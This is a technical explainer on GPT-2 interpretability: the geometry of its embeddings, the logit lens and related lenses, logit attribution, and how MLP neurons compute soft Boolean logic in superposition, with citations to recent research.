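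Subtracting the mean μ from every token embedding and adding it to every position embedding would leave the input to layer 0 unchanged, because the model adds the two embeddings together. GPT-2 would compute exactly what it does now, but the average cosine between token embeddings would be about zero instead of 0.27. So the stored embeddings are far from orthogonal, but the parts that distinguish tokens from one another are fairly close to orthogonal.

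Centring has to come before scaling the token vectors to length one. GPT-2's final LayerNorm adds a fixed vector to the stream, which adds a fixed amount to each token's logit whatever the prompt. This amount tends to be lower for rare tokens. Yamagiwa and colleagues found that the scaled vectors kept this pattern when they were centred first, but lost nearly all trace of it when they were not.

The residual stream has an offset in later layers too. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) compares the average stream vectors of different token types in GPT-2. The centre of these averages is 35 units from the origin at first and 379 by the last layer. The distance from an average to the centre is typically about 0.8 times the centre's distance from the origin in the early and middle layers, and 0.3 times at the end. Even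 if the averages differed from the centre in perpendicular directions, two of them would have a cosine of about 0.6 in the earlier layers and 0.9 in the last. Uncentred cosines between stream vectors therefore mostly measure the offset.

Features that sparse autoencoders find in the stream are more evenly spread than the embeddings, though less evenly than random directions. *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features* (2026) examines 24,576 features for each of GPT-2 small's 12 layers. The most crowded direction has between 10 and 55 times its even share of the features' total squared length. (The paper gives these numbers for the unscaled matrix, but that matrix can't produce a value below 32, so they must refer to the scaled one.) For the token embeddings, the shared direction alone has about 27% of the total, or 207 times its even share of 1/768.

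### Two classes of models

In 2026, Guha compared the embeddings of 45 open models by ε, the mean pairwise cosine plus two standard deviations. ε was about 0.1 or less in 31 of the models and above 0.2 in the other 14. GPT-2 isn't in Guha's table, but Luisto's figures give it an ε of 0.270 + 2 × 0.054, or 0.38, which puts it in the group above 0.2.

| Model | Dimensions | ε | ε for random vectors (2/√d) |
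|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 270M | 640 | 0.42 | 0.08 |
| GPT-2 small (from Luisto's figures) | 768 | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Qwen 2.5 0.5B | 896 | 0.36 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 2,048 | 0.28 | 0.04 |
| TinyLlama 1.1B | 2,048 | 0.06 | 0.04 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4,096 | 0.06 | 0.03 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 16,384 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

Models in the high group are mostly narrower, but width can't be the whole explanation, because Llama 3.2 1B and TinyLlama have the same width and very different values of ε. Nearly all the models in the high group have tied embeddings, meaning they use one matrix for both input and output, as GPT-2 does. Guha found that in models with separate matrices, a token's input and output vectors are largely orthogonal, and suggests that a single matrix can't serve both purposes and keep its vectors spread out. This would fit with an offset that arises on the output side. However, a few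 tied models have a low ε and some untied models have a high ε, so Guha doesn't commit to a cause.

Guha concludes that models in the high group don't seem to use superposition in their embeddings, because vectors with a large average cosine can't serve as distinguishable directions. This doesn't follow for GPT-2, because most of its 0.38 comes from the shared component, which doesn't affect the output probabilities. Without that component, its ε would be at most about 0.15, which is in the gap between the groups. Guha acknowledges that these models may still use nearly orthogonal directions for features inside the network.

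Within the low group, ε tends to fall as models get wider, which Guha reads as a possible preference for stability over capacity. Random vectors would show a similar trend, because their ε is 2/√d.

### Overlap between related features

Some overlap remains after centring, and it isn't necessarily a flaw. Knittel and colleagues noticed high dot products between different versions of the token "the". *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, where features overlap because they are related. In its example, the features for a hand game overlap with one another, as do those for a coin, but the two groups are orthogonal.

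Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, showed how such overlap can help. They trained small autoencoders to compress and reconstruct a list of which of 10,000 common words appear in a passage. To estimate whether a word is present, the network adds up the dot products of that word's vector with the vectors of all the words that are present. If the words are unrelated, the contributions from the other words are noise. But "December" and "Christmas" often appear together, so each is evidence for the other, and the interference from overlap between their vectors makes the estimate more accurate.

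Overlapping vectors also allow smaller weights. If each feature has a vector of roughly unit length, the squared weights add up to about the number of features. A solution that exploits the correlations between features needs a total of only about the number of dimensions. Accordingly, related words clustered most clearly when the autoencoder had only 200 dimensions or when training penalised large weights. These networks are tiny, so they show that overlap can be useful, but not that GPT-2 benefits from it.

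*Semantic Structure of Feature Space in Large Language Models* (Kozlowski and Boutyline, 2026) constructed 32 axes, such as soft-hard and beautiful-ugly, in full-size language models (Llama and Qwen). Each axis was the average difference between the vectors of ten pairs of opposites. Taking differences removes any component that all words share, so a common offset can't explain overlaps between the axes. The cosines between axes closely tracked how strongly the same scales correlated in a survey of 1,750 people. Three directions accounted for over 45% of the variance among the axes in a Llama model with 3 billion parameters and over 33% in one with 70 billion, compared with the 9% expected if the axes were orthogonal.

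Next, they moved a word's vector along one axis and asked the model to rate the word on another. The ratings shifted roughly in proportion to the cosine between the two axes. For example, moving "piano" towards "beautiful" also made the model more likely to call it soft. The effect on other axes was much weaker in the 70-billion-parameter model, but so was the effect on the targeted axis. An earlier paper, *Semantic Structure in Large Language Model Embeddings* (2025), suggested that non-orthogonality may be a "feature" rather than a "bug".

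Useful overlap is compatible with a VSA, where it lets a query for "monetary unit" still find DOLLAR.

### Angles depend on the choice of coordinates

All these cosines assume a particular set of coordinates. Suppose we multiply every write vector w by an invertible matrix A, and every read vector r by the inverse of Aᵀ. Every dot product between a reader and a writer stays the same:

(A⁻ᵀr)·(Aw) = r·w

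The angles between write vectors, however, can change. If the write vectors are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and A stretches the diagonal direction (1, 1) by a factor of three while leaving the perpendicular direction unchanged, the write vectors become (2, 1) and (1, 2), and their cosine rises from 0 to 0.8. The matching read vectors become (2/3, -1/3) and (-1/3, 2/3), and each still has a dot product of 1 with its own write vector and 0 with the other. If a transformer contained only linear readers and writers, nobody could say whether its write vectors were really orthogonal.

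LayerNorm removes most of this freedom. It divides by a standard deviation that is proportional to the length of the residual stream vector after its mean is subtracted. Stretching the stream along some directions changes that length by different factors for different vectors, so no fixed change to the weights can compensate for it. Rotations preserve length, and *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) shows that after moving LayerNorm's mean subtraction and learned scaling into the neighbouring weights, one can rotate the whole residual stream without changing the model's output.

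When LayerNorm's learned scaling is left in place, LayerNorm doesn't allow arbitrary rotations of the coordinates. Sweeney (2026), in *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers*, proved that it then allows only reordering the coordinates and flipping all their signs together. In a control experiment on GPT-2, flipping the signs of coordinates independently changed the logits by 105.8, whereas permitted changes in seven other models changed them by about 0.0001 at most. Reordering, flipping all the signs and rotating all leave cosines unchanged, so the angles between GPT-2's write vectors are properties of the model rather than of the coordinates used to describe it.

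Two smaller choices also affect the measured angles. One is whether to move LayerNorm's scaling into the weights that follow, as Knittel and colleagues did, which changes the angles between read vectors but not between write vectors. The other is whether to delete the part of each write vector that is equal in all coordinates. Deleting it changes some cosines but not the output, because LayerNorm subtracts the mean before any layer reads the vector.

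The Gram-matrix test has a further weakness for attention heads, because a head's output depends on W_O and W_V only through their product. For any invertible 64-by-64 matrix A, replacing W_O with W_O·A and W_V with A⁻¹·W_V leaves the product unchanged. Some choices of A make the 64 write directions exactly perpendicular and others make them almost parallel, without changing what the head does. The same is true of W_Q and W_K. The strong diagonals in the attention plots therefore reflect how training happened to split each product into two matrices. Only the 64-dimensional subspace that a head writes to or reads from is independent of that split. An MLP block's weights can't be changed in this way, because its nonlinear function acts on each neuron separately, so its plots are better evidence about the directions GPT-2 uses.

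## What the logit lens can and cannot see in the stream

Researchers interpret GPT-2's residual stream, and the weights that write to it, by comparing them with the 50,257 token vectors that the model uses to score its next token. They use the token vectors because these have known meanings, and the angles between GPT-2's vectors don't reveal what any of them stands for. The comparison works well for predictions that are nearly finished, and poorly for signals that don't correspond to a word.

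### A prediction at every layer

The blogger nostalgebraist introduced the logit lens in *interpreting GPT* (2020). It has four steps:

1. Run the model on a text and take the stream vector x_ℓ at one position after some layer ℓ.
2. Skip the remaining layers and apply the final LayerNorm.
3. Take the dot product of the result with every token's output vector.
4. Sort the tokens by score, or apply a softmax to get probabilities.

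In symbols,

LogitLens(x_ℓ) = LayerNorm(x_ℓ) · W_U

where W_U is the unembedding matrix. After the last layer, this is the model's actual output. At any earlier layer, it is what the model would output if all the remaining blocks added nothing.

On the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, the early guesses were usually wrong but often sensible. After "GPT-3, an", they included "enormous" and "massive". After "aut", the final prediction was "oregressive", but earlier guesses included "oreceptor". By the middle layers, the final prediction was usually near the top of the ranking.

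The architecture doesn't guarantee this. As nostalgebraist pointed out, a model could rotate the stream at every layer and compute the same function, and the lens would produce nonsense. But residual connections make it easy for a layer to leave existing vectors as they are, and weight decay (a training penalty on large weights) favours many small changes over a few big ones.

### Correcting for the layer

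Other models are harder to read this way. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, found that in two models, BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top token was often just the token that the model had read, in more than half the layers. In GPT-Neo-2.7B, the lens systematically favoured some tokens over others. They traced such failures to two causes: later layers don't add zero on average, and the stream's main directions of variation drift from layer to layer. Their tuned lens corrects for both with a matrix A_ℓ and a vector b_ℓ for each layer:

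TunedLens(x_ℓ) = LogitLens(A_ℓ x_ℓ + b_ℓ)

They train A_ℓ and b_ℓ to reproduce the model's final probabilities rather than predict the true next token, so training doesn't reward the lens for learning facts that the model doesn't know. The trained lens was more accurate than the logit lens in every model family they tested, although they note that the logit lens "works reasonably well for GPT-2".

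*How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?* (2025) reports that in early layers the tuned lens mostly favours very common tokens, while the logit lens does not. Common tokens are the safest prediction when the stream contains little evidence about what comes next, so the tuned lens's better match to the output doesn't mean that an early layer has a definite guess.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) calculate the correction instead of training it. Their Jacobian lens multiplies the stream by J_ℓ, the effect of a small change at layer ℓ on the final stream at the same and later positions, averaged over 1,000 prompts. When Anthropic's model Sonnet 4.5 counted to five, this lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. Its readings are mostly noise in the first third of the model, and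 it covers only concepts that fit in a single token. *A Review of Anthropic's Global Workspace Paper* replicated the core claims on another large model, Qwen 3.6 27B.

GPT-2 small seems to be an exception. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* (2026) compared the two lenses at 11 layers on 60 prompts, and the logit lens did better at every layer. It gave the model's eventual top token a median rank of 43 or better throughout, while the Jacobian lens gave it a median rank in the thousands in the early layers. The author, a self-described beginner, fitted the Jacobian lens on at most 150 sequences. Token frequency also inflated the logit lens's scores. After the author removed a fixed bias towards common tokens, its median rank at layer 0 worsened from 43 to 910. When the logit lens ranks the right token highly in an early layer, it may therefore show only that the token is common.

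### Splitting a logit among its writers

Because the final stream is a sum, each logit is a sum too. If σ is the number that the final LayerNorm divides by on a particular run, and u_t is token t's output vector with LayerNorm's learned scaling merged in, then

logit of t = (u_t·c₁ + u_t·c₂ + …)/σ + constant

where c₁, c₂ and so on are the vectors that the embeddings, heads, neurons and biases have added. (This leaves out the subtraction of the mean.) Direct logit attribution credits each component with its own term. The logit lens at layer ℓ is essentially a running total of the same terms, divided by that layer's σ instead of the final one.

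*Through the Looking Glass* (Oskin, 2026) applied this to a model with GPT-2 small's architecture, trained from scratch without biases. The model has 46,080 components, counting every neuron and each of the 64 channels in every head. For a typical confident prediction, the 53 strongest contributors added up to 90% of the net total that all components contributed to the predicted token. The other components contributed too, but across the whole model, contributions for and against the token mostly cancelled. Those against it were about 20 times as large as the net total, and those in its favour were only slightly larger than that.

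Attribution also can't predict the effect of removing a component. When Oskin removed the top contributors, the predicted token's logit fell by only 42 to 50% of the amount credited to them, because the remaining components read a different stream and changed their outputs.

Direct logit attribution makes a different error when later layers erase what an earlier layer wrote, because it counts the original write and its removal as two large, opposite contributions. Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023), in *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, studied a four-layer model in which six heads in layer 2 removed about 91% of what one head in layer 0 had written. For a sentence about something on the top or the bottom of a cupboard, attribution credited the layer 0 head with favouring "bottom". The credit stayed the same when they fed that head unrelated text, so the head couldn't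 have been using the sentence to choose the word.

### Comparing weights with the vocabulary

A researcher can make the same comparison without running the model by computing the cosine similarity between a neuron's read or write vector and every token vector. Knittel and colleagues did this and did not apply the logit lens to the stream itself. They compared neurons' input weights with centred token vectors and with sums of those vectors, and found many close matches in the first layer.

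For a write vector w in any layer, the dot product u_t·w is what the neuron adds directly to token t's logit per unit of activation, apart from the division by σ. A read vector's match with a token's embedding predicts that the token will activate the neuron, but only if the stream still contains that embedding. This is a reasonable assumption in layer 0 but not in later layers.

Oskin placed each of 512 common tokens at the same position in a set of contexts and averaged the vectors that reached each layer's MLP block, which gave every layer its own table of token vectors. Oskin then used each neuron's read vector to predict the eight tokens that would activate it most. The predictions were right 58.9% of the time with the layer's own table and 7% of the time with the ordinary vocabulary, against 1.6% by chance. A poor match between the vocabulary and a neuron in a later layer is therefore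 weak evidence about what the neuron detects.

Because GPT-2 ties its input and output embeddings, a late neuron whose read vector resembles "to" could be detecting either that the model has just read "to" or that it is about to predict it. Knittel and colleagues suggest the second explanation for the last layer, whose neurons may confirm or weaken predictions already in the stream.

In *Patterns and Messages*, McCormick compared GPT-2 small's neurons with the vocabulary and found some that were easy to interpret, such as a layer 10 neuron that reads "baseball" and writes "player". Many read vectors resembled groups of related words, especially in the first layer, but far fewer write vectors did. The tokens nearest to a vector were often all very common or all very rare, and McCormick filtered out these lists of tokens.

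Every vector has nearest tokens, even a meaningless one. If GPT-2's token vectors were random, a meaningless vector would typically have a cosine of about 0.15 with the closest of them. Related tokens also have similar vectors, so a direction that overlaps with one by accident tends to overlap with the others, and a list of related words doesn't prove that the direction is meaningful.

### Outweighing the input token

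Because GPT-2's input and output embeddings are tied, the current input token starts with a large advantage in the logit lens. The embeddings have an average length of 3.96 and an average cosine of 0.27 with each other, so a typical embedding has a dot product of about 15.7 with itself and 4.2 with another. If the stream contained only the current token's embedding, LayerNorm would increase this difference to about 80 logits (ignoring its learned scaling).

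The layers can reduce this lead without subtracting the embedding. By the last layer, the average stream vector is about 380 units long, so LayerNorm divides by a number almost 100 times as large. The same embedding then gives its token a lead of less than one logit, and a modest write towards another token can overcome it.

In practice the input token loses its top rank much earlier. nostalgebraist found that this happened after the first layer, although the token often stayed within the top few thousand. The rare word "plasma" kept an unusually high rank, perhaps so that later positions could copy it. In Oskin's model, the stream's alignment with the input token fell from 0.45 to nothing within one layer. That could mean that the layer subtracted the embedding, or only that it wrote something much larger in other directions.

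Knittel and colleagues suggest that the output biases help with this "cleaning", but their only evidence is the biases' directions and the large size of the bias in the last attention block. They report no experiment that removes a bias.

There are reasons to doubt that biases cause the model to lose the input token. A bias orthogonal to every token vector changes none of the dot products that the logits depend on. It lengthens the stream vector, so LayerNorm shrinks the input token's score and the correct token's score by the same factor, without changing their order. A bias that isn't quite orthogonal raises or lowers the same tokens' scores at every position, regardless of the input token. Oskin's model also loses the input token without any biases, so the task doesn't require them, though the released GPT-2 might still use them in some way that involves its later layers.

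Sharing one matrix also affects the vectors that the early layers start from. *Weight Tying Biases Token Embeddings Towards the Output Space* (Lopardo, Harish and colleagues, 2026) compared tied and untied versions of OLMo-1B. After the best linear alignment, the tied version's matrix had an average cosine of 0.72 with the untied version's output matrix and 0.53 with its input matrix. A tuned lens also predicted the final output less well from the tied version's early layers. The two versions had different training data, but in other pairs of models the tied matrix was also closer to the output matrix. GPT-2's first layers therefore probably work with vectors that training shaped mainly for scoring predictions.

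### Signals that don't resemble words

In VSA terms, the logit lens is a clean-up step whose memory contains only tokens. If the stream carries a signal that means "the first name in the list", no token matches it, and the lens returns whichever tokens happen to overlap with it. Attention heads can pass positional signals like this to one another. *Spectral Filters, Dark Signals, and Attention Sinks* (2024) hypothesises that models use the directions least aligned with the vocabulary for features that shouldn't affect the next token. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) similarly attributes nonsensical early readings to positional information orthogonal to the unembedding.

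Oskin (2026), in *Off-Axis, On Purpose*, applied the logit lens to five models with GPT-2 small's architecture. On average, the model's final prediction was the lens's top token from layer 9.2 of 12 onward. At 39% of positions, it became the top token only at the last layer. When Oskin passed each attention block's output through the lens, the result was between 75 and 96 degrees from the final logits at every layer. This angle alone doesn't show that attention writes in directions unrelated to the vocabulary, because an output that promoted different tokens from the final logits would also be near 90 degrees.

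In a second, more convincing experiment, Oskin rotated the heads' value vectors by 10 degrees towards the directions that the unembedding reads. This damaged the model's predictions 64 times as much as an equal rotation in a random direction. The difference almost vanished when each position kept its own rotated values instead of averaging them with those of other positions. Attention apparently needs to keep the information it mixes out of the directions that the unembedding reads, because averaging predictions from different positions would blur them.

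In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) computed vectors for tasks such as forming the past tense, using models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Each vector was the average of the stream over prompts with worked examples of the task, minus the average over prompts without examples. Adding the vector to the stream could make a model perform the task with over 90% accuracy, yet the lens translated it into an incoherent list of tokens.

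In 10 of 72 combinations of task and model, the vector worked but the answer didn't appear in the lens's output at any layer of the unmodified model. This is weaker evidence, because the unmodified model may not have computed the answer. In five of the ten cases, however, a small neural network could recover the answer from the stream, so the information was there in a form the lens couldn't decode. Nadaf also tried a restricted tuned lens, which closed only 1 of 14 gaps between steering and reading. This lens could only rescale and shift individual coordinates, so a full tuned lens might have done better.

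### What addition guarantees

John Hewitt argues in *How the Residual Stream is (Not) Linear* that the additive structure of the stream doesn't guarantee that any of these readings is valid. If we add a vector v after layer q, every later layer reads the altered stream and passes it through nonlinear functions, so the final stream changes by v plus the changes in those layers' outputs, which v alone doesn't determine. For the logit lens to show what the model is going to predict, the final stream would have to be a linear function of the middle one, and it isn't. Hewitt concludes that each method has to be judged by its results.

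This is a strong objection to treating an intermediate reading as the model's current prediction, but we can still use the lens to measure direct contributions to the final scores. Whatever the later layers do, x_ℓ remains one term in the final sum, and its dot product with a token's output vector is its direct contribution to that token's score before LayerNorm's division. Hewitt also argues that a block's output isn't linear in its neurons' activations, because a normalisation step follows them. GPT-2 normalises before each block instead, so its neurons' outputs add linearly in the stream.

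Hewitt accepts that adding vectors often changes a model's behaviour in the intended way, and suggests that residual connections may make such functions easier to learn. Belrose and colleagues found causal evidence for the tuned lens. When they removed directions that strongly affected its reading, the model's output also tended to change strongly. Oskin found that a fixed linear map of the incoming stream could account for 74% of a typical layer's update. When the map replaced one layer at the position being read, the model kept the same top token in a median of 92% of predictions. That supports a learned linear correction more than the plain logit lens, which assumes that later layers add nothing. But either lens skips all the remaining layers, not just one, so small errors can accumulate.

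## How MLP neurons test for vectors in the stream and write results back

An MLP neuron in GPT-2 takes a dot product, applies a threshold and writes a vector, which is enough to compute OR, AND or NOT on vectors in the residual stream. Knittel and colleagues looked for neurons that work this way by rebuilding each neuron's read vector from a sum of token embeddings and earlier write vectors. A few of their matches are far too close to be accidental. Their percentages for whole layers are harder to judge, because the same kind of search can find fairly good matches for a random vector.

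### One neuron's cycle

Suppose the stream, after LayerNorm, contains 4 times the unit vector a. A neuron has read vector a, bias -2, and write vector w.

1. The dot product of the stream with the read vector is 4.
2. Adding the bias gives 2.
3. GPT-2's nonlinear function, GELU, multiplies a number by the probability that a standard normal variable falls below it. GELU(2) is 1.95.
4. The neuron adds 1.95w to the stream.

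If a is missing, the input to GELU is -2 and the neuron adds -0.05w, almost nothing. Suppose other vectors in the stream add 0.12 of interference to the input. When a is present, the neuron then writes 2.08w instead of 1.95w, so the error passes through at full size. When a is missing, it writes -0.06w instead of -0.05w, so the threshold suppresses interference only while the neuron is off.

Because LayerNorm rescales the growing stream, a vector from layer 0 has far less effect on a late neuron than on an early one with the same weights.

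### OR, AND and NOT

A neuron can test for two vectors at once if its read vector is their bundle, a + b. If a and b are perpendicular unit vectors, each added to the stream at most once, the dot product is 0, 1 or 2. The bias determines which logical function the neuron computes. The outputs below are for ReLU, which is simpler than GELU and replaces negative numbers with zero.

| Stream contains | Read a + b, bias -0.5 (OR) | Read a + b, bias -1.5 (AND) | Read a - b, bias -0.5 (a AND NOT b) |
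|---|---|---|---|
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| a only | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| b only | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| both | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

For NOT alone, the read vector is -b and the bias is +0.5, so the neuron is active unless b is present. *Logic-Gated Time-Shared Feedforward Networks for Alternating Finite Automata* (2026) uses the same thresholds for any number of inputs n, about 0.5 for OR and n - 0.5 for AND. An exhaustive check of its hand-built networks found no errors.

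GELU makes these results less distinct when its inputs are close to zero. The AND neuron would output 0.35 with both vectors present and -0.15 with one. Making its weights and bias four times as large changes these outputs to 1.95 and -0.05, so a neuron needs fairly large weights to give a clear yes or no. The OR neuron also writes three times as much for two vectors as for one, so its output is not strictly true or false. Adler, Alistarh and Shavit call this soft Boolean logic in *Towards Combinatorial Interpretability of Neural Computation* (2025).

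No single neuron of this type can compute exclusive-or, which is true when exactly one of the two vectors is present. Two neurons can compute it together as ReLU(a + b) - 2·ReLU(a + b - 1), where a and b are now 1 if the corresponding vector is present and 0 if it is absent. This gives 0, 1, 1 and 0 for the inputs (0, 0), (0, 1), (1, 0) and (1, 1).

Testing for two vectors also picks up more noise than testing for one. The read vector a + b has length √2, so the interference from k other unit vectors has a standard deviation of √(2k/768) instead of √(k/768). With nine other vectors in the stream, that is 0.15, well below the margin of 0.5. With 35 others, it is 0.30, and about one test in twenty gives the wrong result.

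### More ANDs than neurons

A thousand yes-or-no inputs form 499,500 pairs, so one layer of GPT-2 small, with 3,072 neurons, can't give the AND of each pair its own neuron. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (Hänni, Mendel and colleagues, 2024) proves that a layer can approximately compute the AND of every pair with far fewer neurons than pairs, provided only a few inputs are on at once. Knittel and colleagues cite an earlier version of this work by Vaintrob, Mendel and Hänni.

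In the construction, each neuron reads a random subset of the inputs with weight 1 and has a bias of -1, so it fires when at least two of its inputs are on. A later component tests whether two particular inputs are both on by averaging all the neurons that read both of them.

At GPT-2's width, suppose each neuron reads 100 of the 1,000 inputs, and four inputs are on. Any two inputs then have about 31 neurons in common, and the average over those neurons depends on the two inputs:

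- If both are on, every one of the 31 neurons outputs at least 1. The average is about 1.2, because some of them also read another active input.
- If one is on, a neuron fires only if it happens to read one of the other three active inputs. The average is about 0.3.
- If neither is on, a neuron has to read two of the four active inputs by accident. The average is about 0.06.

A threshold of 0.75 separates the first case from the other two with few errors. In VSA terms, each read vector is a bundle of 100 inputs, and averaging them cancels most of the accidental overlaps.

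The example assumes that every input has its own dimension. If the 1,000 inputs share 768 dimensions, a sum of 100 input vectors picks up interference with a standard deviation of about 0.72, enough to make many neurons fire wrongly. Each neuron then has to read fewer inputs, so the layer needs more neurons. Hänni and colleagues found that the required width grows roughly with the square root of the number of inputs when inputs share dimensions, but only with a power of the logarithm of that number when each input has its own. These guarantees apply to very large networks. The survey *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) notes that the logarithmic term alone, log₂(m)⁸, is about 25 billion for m = 1 million inputs.

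Knittel and colleagues suggest a related scheme for GPT-2. If certain concepts rarely occur together, one neuron can compute the OR of several of them, and each concept can be an input to several such neurons. A later neuron can then detect one concept by firing only when all of that concept's neurons have fired.

*The Ball and the Box* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calculates how many dimensions a stream needs if a separate neuron reads each AND of two vectors from a sum of k random vectors out of m, where k is much smaller than m. With the bias fixed at -1.5, all the answers are right with high probability once the dimension exceeds about 8k·ln m. For the expected number of errors to approach zero, the dimension must exceed about 16k·ln m. The second requirement is higher because pairs share vectors, so one unusually noisy vector can cause errors in many pairs at once, and these rare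 cases account for most of the average.

A better bias reduces these figures to 2k·ln m and 4k·ln m. Very few pairs have both members present, so the threshold can move from 1.5 towards 2. This leaves a smaller margin for detecting those pairs but a larger one for avoiding false positives among the far more numerous other pairs. For GPT-2's 768 dimensions and a vocabulary-sized set of vectors, the paper's fuller formulas allow sums of about four vectors with the fixed bias and six with the best one, though the formulas are only approximate for such small sums. The similar estimate for detecting single vectors with a halfway threshold was nine.

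The number of ANDs a network can compute is also limited, regardless of interference. *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition* (Adler and Shavit, 2024) considers networks whose weights can encode any chosen list of ANDs. As *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* explains, the weights must hold enough bits to specify the list. The number of ANDs can therefore grow almost as fast as the square of the number of neurons, but no faster. This limit applies to networks that must handle every possible list, and one particular list may need far fewer weights.

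Hänni and colleagues also proved that a sufficiently wide layer with random weights and no biases makes every pairwise AND readable. When two inputs are both on, they move a neuron further if they push it in the same direction than if they push it in opposite directions. Adding the activations of the neurons they push in the same direction and subtracting those of the rest recovers the AND. So a researcher who can read "Michael AND Jordan" from GPT-2's neurons would still have to show that it affects later layers or the output before concluding that GPT-2 computes it for a purpose.

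### What small networks learn

Adler, Alistarh and Shavit checked whether training finds such solutions. They trained a network with 16 inputs and 16 hidden neurons on a formula of eight ANDs joined by OR. After training, the two inputs of each AND had positive weights to a shared set of neurons, and these neurons had clearly negative biases, as the AND construction requires. Inputs 3 and 11, which belonged to the same AND, shared six neurons. Inputs 3 and 4 belonged to different ANDs and shared two neurons, but another neuron, which had a negative output weight, offset much of the false signal from those two.

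One neuron helped compute four different ANDs, although the network had 16 neurons for eight ANDs and didn't need to share them. The paper suggests that training is more likely to reach solutions with shared neurons because more of those solutions exist.

The networks did worse on a harder task, with 32 inputs and ANDs of four inputs each. Errors appeared once there were as many ANDs as neurons, which is far below the ratios that the theory allows. Beyond about 15 to 20 ANDs, a growing share of the neurons that supported a "true" answer had positive biases, so the sign of a bias doesn't reliably identify an AND neuron.

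*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* recounts a dispute over a network trained on another task. In 2025, Braun and colleagues trained 50 neurons to apply ReLU separately to each of 100 inputs. The network beat a baseline that handles 50 inputs perfectly and ignores the rest, so it seemed to be computing more functions than it had neurons. Bhagat and colleagues later showed that the task also rewarded the network for mixing its inputs linearly, and that the advantage disappeared without this mixing.

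*Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (2026), by Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, removed the mixing and changed the training objective. When training penalised squared errors, the network still handled half the inputs and dropped the rest. When it penalised the fourth power of errors, which penalises large errors much more heavily, the network handled all 100 inputs about equally well. Each input used 5 to 7 neurons, and each neuron served 10 to 12 inputs. Moving one input's activation pattern onto another input's neurons switched the output to the second input in every pair tested.

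This is good evidence that training can find computation in superposition, but also that the training objective matters. GPT-2's training used neither of these penalties. The form of the solution also varies. *Compressed Computation* (2025) trained a small network on the all-pairs AND problem and found dense circuits, while the construction by Hänni and colleagues connects each neuron to a sparse random subset of the inputs.

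### Logic in language models

Some neurons in GPT-2 small behave almost like switches. Balogh (2026), in *The Discrete Charm of the MLP*, studied the last layer on 500,000 tokens of text and counted a neuron as active if its GELU output exceeded 0.1. Seven neurons were active for most tokens. Neuron 2123 was active 0.5% of the time when all seven were active and 94.7% of the time when none were. The MLP block also wrote a vector 2.8 times as long when none of the seven were active.

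Balogh also tested 1,000 random choices of seven frequently active neurons and one rarely active neuron, and none produced such a large difference. The pattern was absent in an untrained GPT-2, so training must have created it.

However, the paper overstates the case when it describes neuron 2123 as 93 to 98% mutually exclusive with each of the seven neurons. For neuron 2, the figure is 95.7%, but two independent neurons with the same activity rates would score 89%. Neuron 2 was active in about a third of the cases where neuron 2123 was. The size of the activations also matters. In Balogh's analysis, the neurons' continuous outputs explained 36% of the variation in how much nonlinear processing a token received, while their on/off states explained 22%. The study doesn't identify which vectors in the stream these neurons test for.

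There is less evidence that neurons in deeper layers compute AND. *Explicit Fuzzy Logic in the Feed-Forward Layer* (2026) describes a language model with units designed to combine two inputs logically. All its layers used these units heavily, but only the first used them for two-input logic. In deeper layers, the measured overlap between the two inputs fell tenfold and the units acted as ordinary one-input gates. GPT-2 has a different architecture, so its deeper neurons may behave differently.

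Logic gates can also form between components. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) looked for them in the circuit that predicts which of two names in a sentence should come next. The AND gates usually combined attention heads with different functions. MLP outputs appeared mainly in another type, the ADDER gate, which often combined contributions from early and late layers.

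### Rebuilding read vectors from sums

If GPT-2's neurons test for bundles, their read vectors should resemble sums of vectors that the stream contains. Knittel and colleagues searched for such sums in four steps:

1. For each candidate vector, they listed the neurons whose read vectors were most similar to it.
2. For each neuron, they collected the candidates that had listed it and ranked them by similarity.
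3. They went down the ranking and added a candidate to the sum whenever this increased the sum's cosine similarity with the read vector.
4. They rejected candidates with a cosine below 0.05. They also rejected those below 0.1 unless they increased the overall similarity by more than 0.04.

The candidates were at first only the token embeddings, and later included the write vectors of attention heads and MLP neurons. The sums were unweighted because a weighted sum of enough nearly orthogonal vectors can reproduce any vector.

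In the first layer, more than 80% of neurons reached a similarity of at least 0.5 and more than 95% reached 0.3. In the middle layers, 30 to 50% reached 0.3. A majority did in the first and last layers. Most sums contained up to 40 vectors. The best examples came from the first two layers:

| Neuron | Contents of the sum | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 0, 20 | Words loosely related to maintaining, including "Nevertheless" and "Storage" | 0.73 |
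| Layer 0, 1844 | First names, including "Chris", "Kevin", "Jeff" and "Rebecca" | 0.69 |
| Layer 0, 192 | "being", "Having", "be", "beings" and others | 0.65 |
| Layer 0, 186 | "remarked", "commented", "complained", "said" and others | 0.63 |
| Layer 0, 12 | "CNN", "Cold", "NBC", "lying", "TRUMP" and others | 0.61 |
| Layer 1, 2537 | Minus the write vectors of neurons 2977 and 1993 in layer 0 | 0.91 |
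| Layer 1, 1073 | One write vector of head 4 in layer 1, minus one each from heads 2 and 10 | 0.72 |

The square of the similarity is the share of the read vector's squared length that lies along the sum. This share is 83% at a similarity of 0.91, 25% at 0.5, and 9% at 0.3. A neuron that just reaches 0.3 therefore has 91% of its read vector's squared length in other directions.

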